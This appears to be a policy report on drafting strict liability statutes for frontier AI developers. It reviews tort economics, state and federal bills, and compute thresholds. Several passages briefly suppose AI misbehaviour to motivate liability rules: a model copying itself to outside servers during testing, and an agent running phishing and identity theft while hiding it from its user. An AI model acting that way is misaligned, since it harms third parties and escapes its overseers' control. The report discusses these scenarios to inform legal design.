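# Drafting a Strict Liability Statute for Frontier AI Developers

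## What strict liability does and why the wording matters

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it, even if they took all reasonable care. It belongs to tort law, the part of private law that decides when an injured person can collect money from whoever caused the injury. In most tort cases the injured person has to show carelessness, and American courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. A strict liability statute for frontier AI would extend it to the developers of the most capable AI models, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Legislators and scholars have drafted several versions, and these differ so much that what a developer would have to pay depends on the wording.

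### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Under negligence, the default rule, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. Frontier developers therefore already face suits if they build, store or release a model carelessly and someone gets hurt, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. To decide what care was reasonable, courts compare the burden of a precaution with its benefit. The usual shorthand is the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, which says the defendant should have taken a precaution if its burden B was less than P times L, where P is how much the precaution would have reduced the probability of a loss and L is the size of the loss. To collect damages, a victim must prove that the defendant skipped such a precaution.

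In practice, the negligence inquiry is narrow. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over with an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer might do all the standard fine-tuning (further training to shape the model's behaviour), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) and evaluations before release. If a user then gets around the safeguards and runs a massive internet scam, Weil thinks the developer probably owes nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

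Product liability covers sellers of defective products. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing flaw however careful it was, but in many American states its liability for bad designs and missing warnings depends on something close to whether it acted reasonably. Plaintiffs already use product liability against AI companies. Saunders-Medina (2025), in *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a suit over a chatbot that allegedly failed to intervene when a user expressed suicidal thoughts; the complaint pleads both strict product liability and negligence. Product liability is less suited to some of the accidents that worry people most. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, imagines a model that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes while it is still in testing, before anyone has sold it. Ketan Ramakrishnan,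 in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, includes a developer's internal use of its own model and open-source release among the situations where product liability reaches the limits of its scope.

Strict liability to a stranger requires no sale, defect or carelessness. American common law imposes it through the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of case law that many courts follow, sets two conditions: the activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Blasting is the textbook case. The second condition is the likely obstacle for AI, because courts readily find activities common. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, lists operating a dam, transporting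 hazardous substances and putting on fireworks displays among the activities that courts have classed as common. Even a single gas company's business can count as common because its pipes run everywhere, and a judge might well reason the same way about a chatbot on everybody's phone. Shavell considers the condition a mistake and found no other country that has it. A legislature can leave it out. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants legislation because case law may move too slowly, and it is the expectation of liability that changes what companies do.

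### Why make a careful firm pay

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Steven Shavell, 1980) makes the standard economic argument, which separates how much care a firm takes from how much of the risky activity it does.

Strict liability and negligence lead a firm to take the same care if courts are well informed. Let x be what the firm spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm if the accident happens. The best level of spending for society, x*, minimises the total x + p(x)h. A strictly liable firm pays for both its precautions and the harm, so it minimises the same total and chooses x*. Under negligence, the firm also chooses x* if courts set the standard of care there, because it owes nothing if it meets the standard and owes for the whole harm if it falls short.

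Strict liability requires a judge to know less than negligence does, according to Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Under strict liability, once the victim has traced the harm to the defendant, the judge needs to know only its size. Under negligence, the judge must also work out the best level of care and observe the level the defendant took. Courts lack some of this information, so their negligence rulings leave out precautions they cannot see or have never heard of. For example, a construction firm with an old crane may well buy a safer one if it must pay for every accident. Under negligence it may keep the old one, knowing that a victim would struggle to prove a clear need for replacement.

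This matters more for frontier AI than for cranes, because the precautions are still being invented. Weil observes that nobody yet knows how to build AI systems that stay safe at arbitrarily high levels of capability. A duty of reasonable care would require developers to adopt well-established safety practices, but only a developer that must pay for harm even when it took reasonable care has a financial reason to look for better ones.

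Second, strict liability affects how much of an activity firms undertake. Suppose a blasting job is worth $10,000 to a firm, which can build a $1,000 barrier that lowers expected harm from $20,000 to $15,000. If it took the job, it would build the barrier under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the firm takes the job and clears $9,000, while the neighbours bear $15,000 of expected harm without compensation. Under strict liability, the job would cost the firm $16,000, so it rightly turns the job down.

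Let z be the number of times the firm carries on its activity and b(z) the benefit it gets. Under negligence, the firm expands until the benefit of one more round, b′(z), falls to the cost of due care, x*. Under strict liability, it also pays for the expected harm, p(x*)h, so it stops earlier, where b′(z) = x* + p(x*)h. For an AI developer, z includes how many frontier models it trains and how widely it releases them. Some of the adjustment would come through prices. In Shavell's example, strictly liable taxi drivers raise their fares by the expected harm to pedestrians, and people take fewer taxis.

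All this applies most strongly to strangers. Customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives sellers some incentive to make it safer. A pedestrian, or a hospital that loses its records to an AI-run cyberattack, can't exert that pressure because they aren't buying the product. Trout reviews the later economic literature and reaches a similar view, that liability does less to encourage care towards customers than towards third parties.

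One objection to strict liability is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their exposure. In Shavell's model, pedestrians walk too many miles, and no rule based only on care and harm gives both injurers and victims the right incentives. This seems a minor concern for an engineered pathogen, since victims can do almost nothing to avoid it. Litigation is also expensive. Several estimates that Shavell cites put the cost of the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Strict liability brings more suits, though each should be simpler, and Shavell does not find it clearly more or less expensive than negligence.

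Ramakrishnan, who gives a qualified defence of negligence, raises the harder objection that developers do not capture all the benefits of AI development. A firm that must pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back models that are worth having, and negligence takes more account of this. Weil would pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers leave the harm with other people. That is right in principle, but it depends on subsidies that exist and reach the right projects, and Weil concedes that people can reasonably dispute whether the present ones do.

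Ramakrishnan also worries that the threat of tort suits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, at a time when society relies on them to find those risks. This objection applies at least as strongly to negligence, because an internal memo warning of a danger is excellent evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability, the victim does not need to prove carelessness, though the memo might still help to prove causation. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact is not enough and that governments urgently need to regulate AI development in advance, which is compatible with making the liability rule strict.

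### When the harm is bigger than the firm

So far we have assumed that the firm can pay h. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers what happens when it can't. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Such a person is judgment-proof, meaning that they can't pay the full damages a court could award and so aren't deterred by the part they can't pay.

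In the notation above, a firm with assets y smaller than h acts roughly as if the harm were y. It spends less than x* on care, and if its assets are low enough it spends nothing. It also does too much of the activity. An electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because $100 million is the most it can lose. Such a firm won't necessarily fix the problem by buying insurance. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium on a full $100,000 policy would cover losses that he would never have had to pay.

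Weil argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company that made it and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Harm beyond that level makes no difference to the company's finances. Trout notes that for firms with considerable assets, the problem arises only in large catastrophes. But such catastrophes are a big part of the reason for proposing these statutes.

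### The example developer

To show how much this matters and to compare clauses, this report uses an invented company, called the example developer. It has assets of $20 billion and no insurance, and it faces three independent risks every year. The last column assumes strict liability for every injury, with no cap.

| Yearly risk | Expected harm | Most the developer can pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
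| 10% chance of a $50 million harm | $5 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| 1% chance of a $2 billion harm | $20 million | $2 billion | $20 million |
| 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion harm | $100 million | $20 billion | $2 million |
| Total | $125 million | | $27 million |

(The chance that two of these strike in the same year would change the total payment by about $2,500, so it is safe to ignore.)

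The developer expects to pay $27 million of the $125 million, or about 22%. The remaining $98 million a year all comes from the trillion-dollar risk. That risk makes up four-fifths of the expected harm, yet the developer has less reason to worry about it than about the $50 million accident. Doubling the company's assets to $40 billion would raise its expected payment by only $2 million. Still, the developer expects to pay much more than it would under negligence, where it would expect to pay nothing if it met the standard of care.

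Insolvency weakens strict liability more than it weakens negligence, an awkward result from Shavell's 1986 article that the example also illustrates. A safety measure that halves the trillion-dollar risk and costs $1.5 million a year would bring society a gain of $50 million a year. Under strict liability, the measure would lower the developer's expected payment for that risk from $2 million to $1 million, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, if a court would count the measure as part of reasonable care, the developer would buy it, because it would expect to pay $2 million in damages without the measure and nothing with it.

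This shows that a stricter rule does not always deter more, but it is a weak argument for negligence. If the measure cost $3 million, the developer would refuse it under both rules, and the negligence result depends on the court knowing about the measure. The economist T. Randolph Beard identified a small offset, which Trout discusses. A firm that might go bankrupt spends money on care that it might have lost anyway, which lowers the effective cost of care. With a 0.01% chance of ruin, that reduction is a hundredth of a cent per dollar.

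Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum assets, liability for parent companies and direct regulation of safety, and finds each imperfect. Weil adds punitive damages for near-misses, which are events that cause modest harm but show that much greater harm could easily have happened. A drafter who wants any of these remedies must write them into the statute. A single definition can also eliminate most of the $27 million. If the statute applied only to events causing more than $10 billion in harm, it would still impose strict liability, but the example developer would expect to pay only $2 million a year.

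### The decisions a drafter has to make

1. Which developers and models the statute covers, and whether the test is training compute, cost, capability or company size.
2. How to stop developers from escaping through split training runs, modified copies of a model, or companies with few assets.
3. Which harms count, and who may sue for them.
4. What the victim must still prove, and which defences remain.
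5. Whether to allow punitive damages for near-misses, or civil penalties.
6. Whether developers must carry insurance or otherwise prove that they can pay.
7. Whether to cap liability, and who compensates victims for harm above the cap.
8. How far contracts may shift liability to someone else, and how several liable parties divide the damages.
9. When the statute takes effect, how long victims have to sue, and whether it expires unless the legislature renews it.
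10. Which of these choices work together.

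## The bills, model acts and scholarly designs so far

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted a strict liability statute for frontier AI developers, and no American state appears to have done so. Drafters can still borrow from many existing proposals. Most of the state bills apply when an AI system does something wrongful that nobody intended, however small the injury. The main alternative covers only catastrophes, with no exception for those caused intentionally.

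### Rhode Island's bills and their New York copy

Representative Lauren Carson introduced the first of these bills, H 5224, in the Rhode Island General Assembly in January 2025. The bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would make the developer of a sufficiently large model strictly liable for injuries to people who weren't using it, when the model does something that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it. The developer would not be strictly liable if the user, or a company that modified the model, intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. Senator Victoria Gu introduced a companion bill, S 358, in February.

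Gabriel Weil helped design S 358. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides what it is doing. The user has done nothing wrong, and the victims might lose a negligence suit because the developer may not have skipped any precaution. The bill would require them to prove only that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that the user and any intermediary neither intended nor could have foreseen it.

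H 5224 imposes much less liability than Weil's academic proposal, which combines uncapped strict liability with punitive damages for near-misses. The bill has no cap either, but it doesn't provide for punitive damages and leaves deliberate misuse to existing law. It would not make the developer strictly liable for the internet scam in Weil's earlier example, because the user intended the fraud. Weil defended this limit in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), calling the bill "balanced" and "innovation-friendly".

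Neither version got out of committee. On 11 February 2025, the House Judiciary Committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study, and on 18 March a Senate committee did the same with S 358, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (*HB 5224*, 2025; *SB 358*, 2025). Another tracker, BillTrack50 (2025), lists the Senate bill as dead on 20 June.

On 9 June 2025, Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced A 8833, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Its liability rule, presumption about an AI system's state of mind and two defences repeat Rhode Island's H 5224 almost word for word, but it omits that bill's provisions on fine-tuned and derivative models. Weil has described helping to design the Rhode Island bill, and the New York text plainly comes from the same draft. A 8833's last recorded step was a return to committee on 7 January 2026, according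 to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). It will lapse when the two-year session ends this month unless both houses pass it first.

Both texts draw on California's SB 1047, the frontier AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost matches SB 1047's, as does the instruction to price the computing at average cloud rates when training starts. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against severe harms. The later drafters borrowed its test for who is covered but attached a stricter liability rule.

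Carson tried again in February 2026 with H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It drops the size threshold and protects users as well as strangers. It also drops the word "strictly", though developers would still be liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". But it strengthens the two defences so that they would defeat ordinary negligence claims too. The rewrite seems hurried, because the defences still refer to a "covered model", a term the bill no longer defines.

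Rhode Island's bill also failed. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists the House-only bill for "individuals injured by artificial intelligence" among the session's failures. The legislature did pass narrower laws on companion chatbots, AI in mental health treatment and AI note-taking in medical appointments. Legislators there seem willing to regulate particular uses of AI, but much more hesitant to adopt a general liability rule.

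### Proposals for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the main alternative, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), in July 2026. It is a model bill with blanks for a state to fill in. It declares that developing, training and releasing frontier models is an abnormally dangerous activity, so victims would not have to argue about whether AI is too common to qualify. Developers would be strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm. The act has no exception for misuse, so it would cover the scam if the scam did enough damage.

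The institute had already recommended the "abnormally dangerous" label in advice on the US Senate's AI roadmap, along with a presumption of negligence for somewhat less capable systems. The ARCH Act omits that presumption. A companion model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), instead treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A state could pass both bills, because the ARCH Act preserves all of a victim's other claims.

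No state appears to have introduced the ARCH Act. It is too early to judge its prospects, because most state legislatures had finished for the year by July, and their first real chance to introduce it will come in the sessions that open in January 2027.

Cristian Trout has the most developed scholarly design for liability that covers only catastrophes. Trout would make developers' liability for a narrow set of catastrophes strict, limited and exclusive, so developers would pay regardless of how careful they were, up to a cap, and nobody else would pay. The design is modeled on nuclear power law, which makes a plant's operator liable for an accident and requires the operator to carry insurance.

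Weil and Trout both start from the judgment-proof problem. Weil wants courts to punish developers for smaller accidents that reveal the larger risk, which works only if such accidents happen and courts recognise them. Trout wants an insurer with its own money at stake to supervise the developer, but that insurer would have to judge a risk that has never materialised.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote two model acts that are often grouped with strict liability proposals. Both are mainly licensing schemes. In announcing its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the group promised permits, hardware monitoring and "civil liability reform", but did not say that the reform would be strict liability. A LessWrong forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quotes a Politico Pro report that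 the draft had no sponsors in Congress. The successor, which the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a year later, sets "a standard of care", which is the language of negligence, so a drafter should not count the 2025 act as a precedent for strict liability.

### Federal proposals and lookalikes

Until October 2026 the best-known federal bill was the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. Only part of it imposes strict liability, though people sometimes describe the whole bill that way. A developer would be strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to use, even if the developer took all possible care. The bill's other claims, for bad design and missing warnings, require proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Hawley compared AI with a toy car that breaks and injures a child,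 according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The comparison suits a chatbot sold to families better than a model that escapes during testing. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee as S. 2937, *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025).

Two more federal texts followed a run of incidents with AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced one of them, a bill on hacking by AI agents with both civil and criminal liability, as *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would owe damages only if they had not reasonably restricted their models' hacking capabilities, so the bill depends on reasonableness,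 as Vermont's H.792 does.

Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts went further on 7 October with a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. That makes the draft the closest thing to a federal strict liability bill.

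| Text | Sponsor or author | Date | Approach | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 5224 | Carson | January 2025 | Strict, for unintended wrongful conduct by large models | Held for further study, February 2025 |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Gu | February 2025 | Companion to H 5224 | Died June 2025 |
| New York A 8833 | Bores | June 2025 | Nearly the same as H 5224 | In committee, January 2026 |
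| Rhode Island H 8052 | Carson | February 2026 | Similar rule for models of any size | Failed in the 2026 session |
| ARCH Act | Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | Strict, for catastrophes only | Apparently not introduced in any state |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan | October 2026 | Liability despite reasonable care | Draft |
| Weil's design | Weil | 2024 | Strict and uncapped, with punitive damages | Scholarly proposal |
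| Trout's design | Trout | 2024 | Strict, capped and exclusive, for catastrophes | Scholarly proposal |
| Center for AI Policy acts | Center for AI Policy | 2024 and 2025 | Licensing plus liability reform; standard of care in 2025 | Model acts |
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin and Hawley | September 2025 | Reasonable care; strict for defective products | Referred to Senate Judiciary |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley and Murphy | October 2026 | Reasonable limits on hacking ability | Introduced |
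| California SB 1047 | Wiener | 2024 | Reasonable care | Vetoed September 2024 |

### Who supports these proposals and who opposes them

The Rhode Island sponsors presented their bill as one about accidents. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Gu asks who is responsible when a system does something harmful that its user never intended. Carson cites the fully self-driving cars due on Texas roads that year. This was an odd example for the 2025 bill, because a car's software would probably fall below the $100 million training threshold, though the 2026 version would cover it.

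Rose (2026), a member of Rhode Islanders for Personal Privacy, supported H 8052 by comparing AI to employees. A company can be liable when its staff do wrong on the job, so Rose argues that replacing them with AI should not leave the victim with nobody to sue. This is a good argument for making somebody pay, but the employer in the comparison is the business that used the AI. Holding the firm that trained the model liable requires a further argument.

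The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few labs have access to the evidence about design and training, and that developers use their bargaining power to shift liability by contract to smaller firms that can't test or fix the model.

The most detailed opposition is a letter against H 8052 from TechNet (2026), a network of technology companies. TechNet argues that liability regardless of care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". Shavell's analysis showed that the opposite is true for a firm that can pay its damages. TechNet would prefer defences for reasonable care, state-of-the-art compliance and adherence to recognised safety frameworks. The reasonable-care defence alone would turn the bill into a negligence statute.

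TechNet's objection about open-source models is stronger. A developer who releases a model freely could owe damages for a stranger's use of it, despite having no control over that use and earning no revenue from it. H 8052 makes this problem worse than the 2025 bill did because it has no size threshold, so it could apply to a small research group as well as to OpenAI. TechNet also objects to the presumption about mental states, arguing that AI systems have no intentions, and considers the two defences too vague for a model that performs thousands of different functions.

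The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argues that whoever controls a step should be responsible for it, and that deployers usually understand a system's uses and risks better than its original developer. H 8052 partly addresses this, because the developer is not liable if the harmful conduct resulted from the user's negligence. The coalition's letter describes a bill limited to certain models and to non-users, which was true of the 2025 text but not of the 2026 text before the committee. The coalition also warns that the state could lose access to the most advanced models, and mentions a medical billing start-up founded by two Brown University students. The 2025 threshold would have protected such a firm, but under the 2026 text it could count as a developer if it fine-tuned a model of its own.

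Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, has criticised S 358 as part of a coming patchwork of state rules that would burden small developers. Weil replies that strict liability imposes no compliance requirements that could vary by state, so a developer has the same incentive everywhere to make its system safe enough to justify the liability risk. Strict liability does avoid conflicting paperwork, but the proposals already differ over which models count, who may sue and how bad the harm must be. A developer would still have to work out its liability separately for Rhode Island and for a state that passed the ARCH Act.

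The Trump administration speaks favourably of liability but opposes writing new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. Taken literally, his statement describes strict liability, but Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, want to rely on existing law. Legal experts told Eastland (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026) that existing law may be too weak and has few precedents for harm by AI agents.

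Some proposals would reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give certain developers civil immunity. OpenAI supports Illinois SB 3444, which would protect developers from some suits over large-scale harm if they published safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). SB 3444 and the ARCH Act use nearly the same threshold for catastrophe, 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, but SB 3444 would limit liability above it, while the ARCH Act would impose liability.

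Congress could also preempt the state bills. A bipartisan House draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would clearly cover the ARCH Act, which declares development itself abnormally dangerous. There would be a better argument that Rhode Island's approach survives, because it attaches liability to what a system does to a victim.

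## Defining who is covered: compute, cost, capability or company size

A coverage test can include firms whose models pose little danger or exclude firms whose models pose a lot. Legislators wrote most existing tests for laws that require safety reports, under which a harmless firm that is covered has to produce paperwork every year. Covering a harmless firm is less of a burden under a strict liability statute, because a firm whose model hurts nobody owes nothing, although it may still pay more for insurance and legal advice. Excluding a dangerous firm is a serious mistake. If the example developer fell outside the statute and met the standard of reasonable care, its expected payment would drop from $27 million a year to nothing, while the expected harm stayed at $125 million. The drafter of a liability statute can therefore justify covering more firms than a regulator would.

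### Compute plus cost

The New York State Assembly's A 8833 and the Rhode Island General Assembly's 2025 bill cover a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost exceeded $100 million. Both bills took these tests from SB 1047. The cost is based on average cloud prices at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Rhode Island's bill adds lower thresholds for fine-tuned models.

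The cost test can stop covering models of a given size as computing gets cheaper. Suppose that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $139 million and the statute covers the model. Below $1.44 an hour, an identical model costs less than $100 million to train, and its developer owes nothing under the statute. If all the example developer's risk came from one model of just over 10^26 operations, a drop from $2 to $1.40 an hour before training began would cut the training cost to about $97 million and eliminate the developer's entire $27 million.

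Faster chips have the same effect. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second in a low-precision number format, and that 40% of that capacity is used. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million at $2 per chip-hour. A model would need about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million, so the cost test now determines which models are covered, and the 10^26 threshold in the text has no effect.

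The cost test keeps universities and start-ups outside the statute as large training runs become affordable, without any action by the legislature. But cheaper chips don't make a model safer, so it seems better to leave the cost test out and review the compute threshold from time to time.

Letting developers assess their own costs is also risky. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn of "widespread null compliance", citing an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. In a lawsuit, a court could at least review whether the assessment was reasonable. But neither bill specifies whether "average market prices" means hourly rentals or the lower rates that large customers get on long contracts, and the difference could easily be 60 cents.

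Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is over the compute threshold either. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the computing that went into AI models, once put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Epoch AI had GPT-4.5 over the threshold by May 2026. When Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

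For this model, the cost is easier to establish. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of both ranges give 86 million chip-hours, or $173 million at $2 per chip-hour. A victim could demand the training records after filing suit, but would have to file without knowing whether the statute applied. A drafter could solve this by including a presumption that a model is covered unless its developer produces records showing otherwise.

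### How many models are over 10^26

CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI tracked only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

The true number is almost certainly higher, because developers publish little. An older Epoch AI list also put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, though it marked the figure as speculative. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27, thirteen times the threshold, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 possibly took as many. If those guesses are even roughly right, the cost test wouldn't help the developers of the flagship models for some years, but it would help the firms just behind them.

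Crossing a threshold of 10^26 operations is no longer difficult for a large company. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the site could reach 10^26 in about six days.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030 (range 61 to 528). It warns that regulators would have to handle many models or raise the threshold. This is a serious problem for an agency that must read 200 safety reports, but it matters much less for liability because courts would deal only with the models that hurt someone.

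### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Compute became the usual threshold because models trained with more of it tended to be more capable. Reinforcement learning, inference compute and distillation have since weakened that link.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, is usually part of post-training, the stage after the main training run, or pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that until about September 2024 most developers used 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques then let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million and $2 million. The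 first model would easily meet A 8833's cost test, but the second would fall far short. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 while beating it at tasks such as coding. It expected the trend to reverse with GPT-6, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon be a large expense.

If so, a lot depends on whether post-training counts towards the 10^26. A 8833 doesn't settle this. It defines a developer as whoever performs the "initial training" and defines fine-tuning separately, so a developer could argue that only the first run counts. New York's frontier transparency law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is clearer. As amended, it counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. California's SB 53 has a similar rule. A liability statute should copy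 this rule. Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 settles whether to count the compute behind a larger model that generated training data for a smaller one, a question Epoch AI raises.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. It also found that every existing threshold ignores inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of what a model can do. Such a measure would be hard to write into a liability statute because customers decide how much inference to buy. A developer couldn't know when it released a model whether the statute would apply, and one customer's heavy use might push a small developer over the threshold.

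Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. The small model keeps much of the larger one's capability, but its own training run can use very little compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that anything the best models can do is likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. A fixed compute threshold would miss most of these open models.

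The threshold can also cover models that are less capable than some it excludes. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Researchers disagree about whether laws should use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds some who support them if legislators design them well, others who would avoid them, and others who would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds because compute is an objective measure and allows early intervention, whereas capability tests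 can't cover every risk. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute alone, but think it can work as a cheap first filter.

Most of the debate over thresholds is about regulation in advance, where regulators must identify dangerous models before they cause harm. Precision matters less in a liability statute, because nobody pays until a model has hurt someone, so covering a large but harmless model matters little. The serious weakness of a compute threshold is that it misses small, capable models. A drafter can reduce this weakness by using compute to decide which firms are covered, then making each of those firms liable for harm from any of its models.

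### Capability

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act combines a compute test with a capability test. The compute test applies to the developer, who must have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The figure is in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. The developer must also have a frontier model, which the act defines as one that can handle at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing catastrophic harm. The model that causes the harm need not be the one that exceeded the compute threshold. If a large developer distilled its flagship into a small model and the small model caused a catastrophe, the developer would still be liable.

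It may be impossible to prove that a model has the capability until it causes a catastrophe. This hardly matters in a victim's lawsuit, because a model that has killed 100 people was clearly capable of doing so. The uncertainty also does a developer little harm beforehand, since the act makes it pay only for catastrophes and it will never be liable for a model that can't cause one.

The objection is stronger for measures that apply before any harm occurs. The act lets the attorney general seek injunctions, and a request to stop a model that hadn't yet hurt anyone would probably lead to a dispute between experts over what it could do. An insurance requirement would raise the same difficulty. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer can estimate compute before training, but can measure capability only once the model exists. The capability test therefore has very little effect in a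 statute that only compensates victims of catastrophes, but it makes it hard to know which developers have duties if the statute also imposes them in advance.

A more precise capability test would use scores on evaluations, for example of how well a model finds software vulnerabilities. Bommasani and colleagues consider this promising because it measures the risk directly, though people don't yet agree on which evaluations to trust. A worse problem for liability is that developers would have a reason to test less thoroughly if a high score brought them under the statute's strict liability. Independent testers would therefore have to run the evaluations, and developers would have to give them full access.

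The European Union's AI Act combines a compute threshold with case-by-case designation. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and officials can also designate smaller models based on benchmarks, the number of users and other evidence. A liability statute could give an agency the same power, but a designation could change the developer's conduct only if it came before the harm.

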